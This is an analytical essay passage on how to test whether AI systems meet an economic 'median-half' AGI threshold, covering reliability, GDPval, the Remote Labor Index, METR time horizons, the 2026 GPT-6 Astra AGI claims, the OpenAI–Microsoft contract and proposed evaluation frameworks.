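The formula counts a task if the system's work, q(t), is at least as good as the median person's. It treats q(t) as one fixed number, but a real system may do the same task well on one attempt and badly on the next. The formula also leaves out how much help the system gets, what it costs to run and how long the work goes on. Testers have to settle these points before they can say whether a current system passes.

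### What "performs a task" can require

Someone who says that an AI system can do a small shop's accounts might have any of these requirements in mind:

- Quality: the accounts are as good as the median bookkeeper's, or merely good enough for the owner to accept.
- Reliability: the system produces such accounts half the time, or 99 times out of 100.
- Supervision: the system works alone, or a person sets up each step and checks the result.
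- Cost: the system is cheaper than a bookkeeper, or may cost any amount.
- Length: the system turns one folder of receipts into one set of accounts, or keeps the books for a year and chases the missing invoices.

If testers give the system the same task many times, they can build reliability into the formula by setting s(t) to 1 only when

> P(q(t) ≥ m(t)) ≥ ρ

Here P is the share of attempts that reach the median, and ρ is the reliability the testers require. One argument for setting ρ at one half is that a randomly chosen bookkeeper also reaches the median about half the time, but this ignores how bad the failures are. A system that usually does excellent work might occasionally invent an invoice, which is worse than the untidy accounts a weak bookkeeper may produce.

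Reliability also affects how much supervision a system needs. Suppose a bookkeeper takes an hour to prepare a set of accounts and 20 minutes to check one, and the system gets 90% of sets right. If nobody can tell in advance which sets are wrong, the bookkeeper has to check them all and redo one in ten, which takes an average of 26 minutes per set. The business still needs a bookkeeper for this work, but for less than half as much time.

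### GDPval: blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of how well AI does paid work, in September 2025. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, an OpenAI researcher, calls it a key way for the company to measure progress towards AGI. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers, social workers and real estate brokers. According to Gizmodo, there are 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

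The professional who wrote each task also produced the human version of the work. Other professionals from the same field then compared it with the AI's version, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or both were equally good. The AI is therefore being compared with practitioners. OpenAI describes them as experts, so their work is probably somewhat better than the median practitioner's.

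In the first results, on the 220 published tasks, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a close second. In later results, several models exceeded 50% and the best reached about 74%.

People may read these figures as the share of tasks on which a model matches a professional, but they are averages of a different kind. Let p(t) be the chance that graders prefer the system's work on task t or call it a tie. The average win-or-tie rate is

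> W = Σ w(t) · p(t)

If the human comparator is at the median, testing a system against the median-half threshold requires the share of tasks on which p(t) is at least one half. Four invented systems, each tested on 100 equally weighted tasks, show how much the two numbers can differ.

| Chance of a win or tie | Average rate W | Share of tasks with a chance of at least one half |
|---|---|---|
| 48% on every task | 48% | 0% |
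| 96% on 50 tasks, 0% on the other 50 | 48% | 50% |
| 74% on every task | 74% | 100% |
| 100% on 49 tasks, 49% on the other 51 | 74% | 49% |

The share is always greater than 2W − 1, so an average of 75% would guarantee that a system reached the professionals' level on more than half of the tasks. An average of 74% falls just short of guaranteeing this. But a real system is very unlikely to have the profile in the last row, so the best model probably reached that level on more than half of GDPval's tasks.

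Counting ties makes the test more lenient. Suppose two equally good professionals compete, and graders call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each professional wins 40% and ties 20%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model with a 50% rate would then be slightly worse than the professionals.

Results also vary with the type of file. The Decoder reports that GPT-5's win rate was 36% on Excel spreadsheets, 49% on a mixed group of other formats, and much lower on plain text. It suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals may have impressed the graders even when the content was no better. Clients may reward good presentation too.

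OpenAI could estimate the share of tasks directly, but it would need many comparisons for each task. Estimating p(t) to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 comparisons per task, so the 220 published tasks would require about 22,000 comparisons.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a much harder test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, which use software and take many steps on their own, could complete whole projects that freelancers had already done for pay. The 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work.

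The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and the median price was $200. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that need conversations with a client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They drew on 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

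Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and give it one of three grades:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

The "automation rate" is the share of projects that get one of the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Three evaluators now judge each project as a whole and vote. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

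The comparator is again a practitioner. The team recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. They provided samples of their past work, and the team narrowed 550 projects down to 240, partly by checking quality. The accepted samples are probably better than the median freelancer's ordinary work. Nobody has reported how often a second freelancer, given the same brief, would match the first. Without this number, it is hard to tell what automation rate would correspond to the practitioner median.

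The best score has risen very quickly.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). In November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so its true rate would be between 35% and 48%, which is below half.

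Welingelichte Kringen also reports that, according to the Center for AI Safety, the score doubles every three months. It can double only once more, to about 83%, because a second doubling would put it above 100%.

Some of the increase came from better conditions for the agents. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the money ran out. These changes make the July scores a better guide to what the models can do, but they also mean that the increase since launch overstates how much the models themselves improved.

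Only 15.8% of Fable 5's projects succeeded, so if it had spent its full $150 on every project, each one that clients would accept would have cost about $950. That is more than the average freelancer's price of $633, and it doesn't include paying someone to find the successful projects.

Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on how the projects are weighted. At least half of the projects cost $200 or less, so the cheapest half together cost at most $24,000, out of a total of nearly $144,000. An agent that completed only the cheapest half would have an automation rate of 50%, but would have done at most 17% of the work by value.

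### Why the two tests disagree

In tests from the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 nearly matched the experts on GDPval, but Scale Labs lists its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index as 1.67%, or four projects out of 240.

One reason is that, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out, GDPval uses detailed descriptions of self-contained tasks, which need little background knowledge, whereas real clients leave things out. A freelancer has to work out what the client wants, but in GDPval the person who wrote the task has already done much of this.

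GDPval tests many ordinary office documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, building plans, animation and music. In the index's early results, the projects that agents completed successfully were mostly sound effects, images such as logos, written reports and data searches. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too early. Some projects failed for more than one reason. In some sets of house designs, the building changed from one view to the next.

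A project can also fail because of one bad part. If a project has five independent parts, each with a 48% chance of being good enough, all five will be good enough only about 2.5% of the time. This equals the best early score on the Remote Labor Index, but project length is probably not the main reason for that low score. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything did slightly better. Agents finished some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs people can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

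In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks in both tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do whole jobs. So even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could handle a job's meetings, changes of plan and months of responsibility for the result.

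The choice of tasks can lower a score as well as raise it. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scores 12% on their test of 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. They think it is a mistake to build such a test from shares of GDP or from the O*NET list, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. Their test is a reasonable way to track the best models, but it doesn't measure whether those models meet the median-half threshold, which weights each field by its share of the economy.

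### How reliability changes the answer

METR's time horizon is the length of task a system completes with a given reliability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. When it introduced the measure in March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour for 50% reliability and about 15 minutes for 80%.

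A simple curve fits this pattern. If h is the 50% horizon, let the chance of success on a task that takes a person x hours be

> p(x) = 1 / (1 + x/h)

The horizon at reliability ρ is then h(1 − ρ)/ρ. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. It shows the system's horizon at each level of reliability and the share of tasks it could do from an invented list, in which 30% of the tasks take half an hour, 30% three hours, 20% twelve hours and 20% a month.

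| Reliability required | Horizon | Share of the list | Verdict at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 80% | Passes |
| 80% | 4 hours | 60% | Passes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 30% | Fails |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 0% | Fails |

The same system counts as able to do most of the tasks on the list or none of them, depending on the success rate required. For a first draft of a report, 50% may be enough, because a person can discard a bad one. For payroll, even 80% is too low, because a clerk who paid the wrong amount one month in five would soon lose the job.

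However, time horizons can't replace a task list. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where longer work tends to be harder for AI. Longer projects don't tend to be harder for AI on the Remote Labor Index, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons fit those results poorly. A system with a programming horizon of several days might still be unable to draw a consistent floor plan.

### The verdict for late 2026

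The best systems probably meet the median-half threshold, even when compared with the median practitioner, if the list contains only self-contained desk tasks and one attempt at each is enough. The main evidence is GDPval's 74%. The systems don't meet the threshold on whole freelance projects, although Fable 5.2 is close at 41.3% and could match a median freelancer if the reference work is unusually good.

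Current systems almost certainly miss the threshold if the list covers the whole economy and tasks are weighted by wages. Dingel and Neiman estimated that jobs that can be done entirely from home pay 46% of US wages. If Fable 5.2's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index held for all of that work, the model could do about 19% of the economy's work by value. This figure is crude because the index excludes much home-based work and the 46% estimate leaves out desk tasks in other jobs. But these errors would have to be very large to bring the total to half.

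With the whole-population median, current systems may pass easily, but only because most adults can't do most specialised tasks.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd tested the systems of early 2026 against four prominent definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, and found that they met none. He said that an AI would have to be preferable to a human for almost any job to meet the charter's definition, which is stricter than the charter's "most" and much stricter than the median-half threshold. He also said that AI was worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. That gap may have narrowed since, but neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests such work.

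### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra to journalists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told them it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said people might look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model, and that he personally thought "we're there". Four days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

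*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a level of evidence. Brockman said he was impressed that Astra can operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. These abilities are relevant to office work, but they don't show how much of the economy's work Astra can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

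Information Age asked two Australian specialists for their views. Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey, said he was sure researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures count only against definitions that require success at everything. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to an economic threshold for general intelligence on much the same grounds as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to support the claim.

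#### The missing GDPval score

GDPval is closer to the charter's definition than OpenAI's other tests, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains no GDPval score. On other tests of professional work in the announcement, Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks. The system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model, has no GDPval score either, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches (2026). The newsletter says the omission doesn't disprove AGI, just as a high score wouldn't prove it, but is worth asking about.

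Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, GDPval-AA v2, which also covers 44 occupations. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra ranked significantly lower on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's rank depends on which other models are included, so this result doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

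When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it mentioned a follow-up test, GDPval v2, an internal test based on longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. That gain could be from 45% to 51%, or from 20% to 26%. Without the starting score, nobody outside OpenAI can judge from the gain whether the model has reached the level of professionals.

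#### Two scores on the same games

AGI Society, an organisation for AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. These tests include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and a list of ten varied tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and that nobody has directly tested Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. For the Turing test, for instance, the society's table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

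The review also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Astra should not be credited with the proof, because a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

The strongest evidence in the review comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

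| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write down | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its own hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

The standard harness gives every company's models the same conditions, so it compares them more fairly. The other set-up shows what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. Both tests are legitimate, and a company using Astra for a job would choose whichever set-up worked best. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

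The amount of reasoning the model does also affects its score. Astra's results range from 17.5% to 99.9% across both harnesses and six reasoning settings. Live Science reports that a draft of the launch announcement gave 98.6% while the live page gave 99.9%, and quotes critics who see the change as a sign of repeated testing to get the best figure. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results for different reasoning settings, and OpenAI's announcement says it reports the highest score from any setting. This makes the change less suspicious, but choosing the best of six results still makes the model look better.

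On 96% of levels, Astra with the second harness used fewer actions than the median person who finished. This result has the same form as the median-half threshold, since both use the share of tasks on which a system beats a human median. Astra passes by a wide margin on these tasks, and the bar is higher than a median of everyone who tried because it includes only people who finished. But the games would have practically no weight among economically valuable tasks, since they are not part of ordinary paid work and ARC Prize paid people to play them only to measure human performance. They also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

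### When money depended on the word

OpenAI pays Microsoft, one of its largest investors, a share of its revenue. Under their earlier agreement, these payments would end once OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to say it had, and Microsoft had a reason to disagree.

The charter's definition would have been hard to apply in such a dispute, because it has no percentile, task list or weights. According to press reports that Tech Trenches summarises, a 2023 contract between the companies tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants could apply that threshold more easily than "most economically valuable work", but it measures profit rather than how much work AI can do. If several companies sold equally capable systems, competition might keep prices so low that no company made $100 billion, even if AI did half of all paid work. A company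 could also make that much profit from a product that did only a few kinds of work.

In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. A panel would have reduced the conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed to agree on a definition of AGI.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This meant OpenAI could announce AGI without changing what it owed Microsoft, and Microsoft no longer had that reason to challenge the announcement. When journalists asked Brockman about AGI at the Astra launch 129 days later, he said that reaching it no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches considers the order of these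 events telling but does not claim to know the motive.

The median-half threshold would have been a more relevant test than profit, but hard to write into a contract. With billions of dollars at stake, each side would have argued for the reference population, task list and weights that suited it. They would have had to agree on all of these, along with the required reliability and cost, before either side knew how the next model would score.

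### Proposals for settling such claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a way to compare definitions before anyone applies them. It groups them into five families and scores a leading example of each on five criteria:

- whether testers can agree on the result;
- whether the definition requires breadth that no one can narrow after seeing the results;
- whether it specifies if the system must act on its own initiative;
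- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans;
- whether results stay comparable over time.

| Family, with an example | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than humans on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
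| Levels of ability (DeepMind's grid) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities (the ten-ability score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework has no total score because adding the marks would hide the disagreements. It also records who wrote each definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. In the dispute over payments, for example, it would have shown that OpenAI wrote the charter and stood to gain from meeting its definition.

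By the same criteria, the median-half threshold would probably score better than the charter on the standard of comparison if it named the reference population. Fixing the task list at a set date would improve its score on stability. The threshold would still score poorly on autonomy unless it also specified how much supervision the system may have.

The framework was tested on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could be confirmed only under the first family of definitions, and the economic family allowed no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The test used evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is out of date. The claim failed under the efficient-learning family partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but OpenAI now reports 95% for Astra on that benchmark.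 One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, ran the test and gave all the marks, so other people might score the definitions differently.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which is based on actual work. A judge designs several days of work for someone with a computer, an internet connection and programs such as Zoom. For example, the judge might train the worker to answer calls for a call centre, then have them take calls, with feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

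Neither the AI nor the human knows the work in advance, so developers can't prepare for it as they can for a published list of tasks. The training period also tests the ability to learn, which the median-half formula doesn't measure, and several days of calls would expose a system that works well only half the time. Ng wants the test to reduce hype and would be pleased if every system failed it. He thinks companies announce AGI by setting a lower bar than the public has in mind, which misleads students about what to study and executives about where to invest.

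However, results from one call-centre job would be weak evidence about the rest of the economy. To use Ng's test for the median-half threshold, judges would need to draw many jobs at random from a weighted list. With 30 jobs, the margin of error near one half would be about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 400 jobs. At three days each, the human comparison workers would need 1,200 days to complete them.
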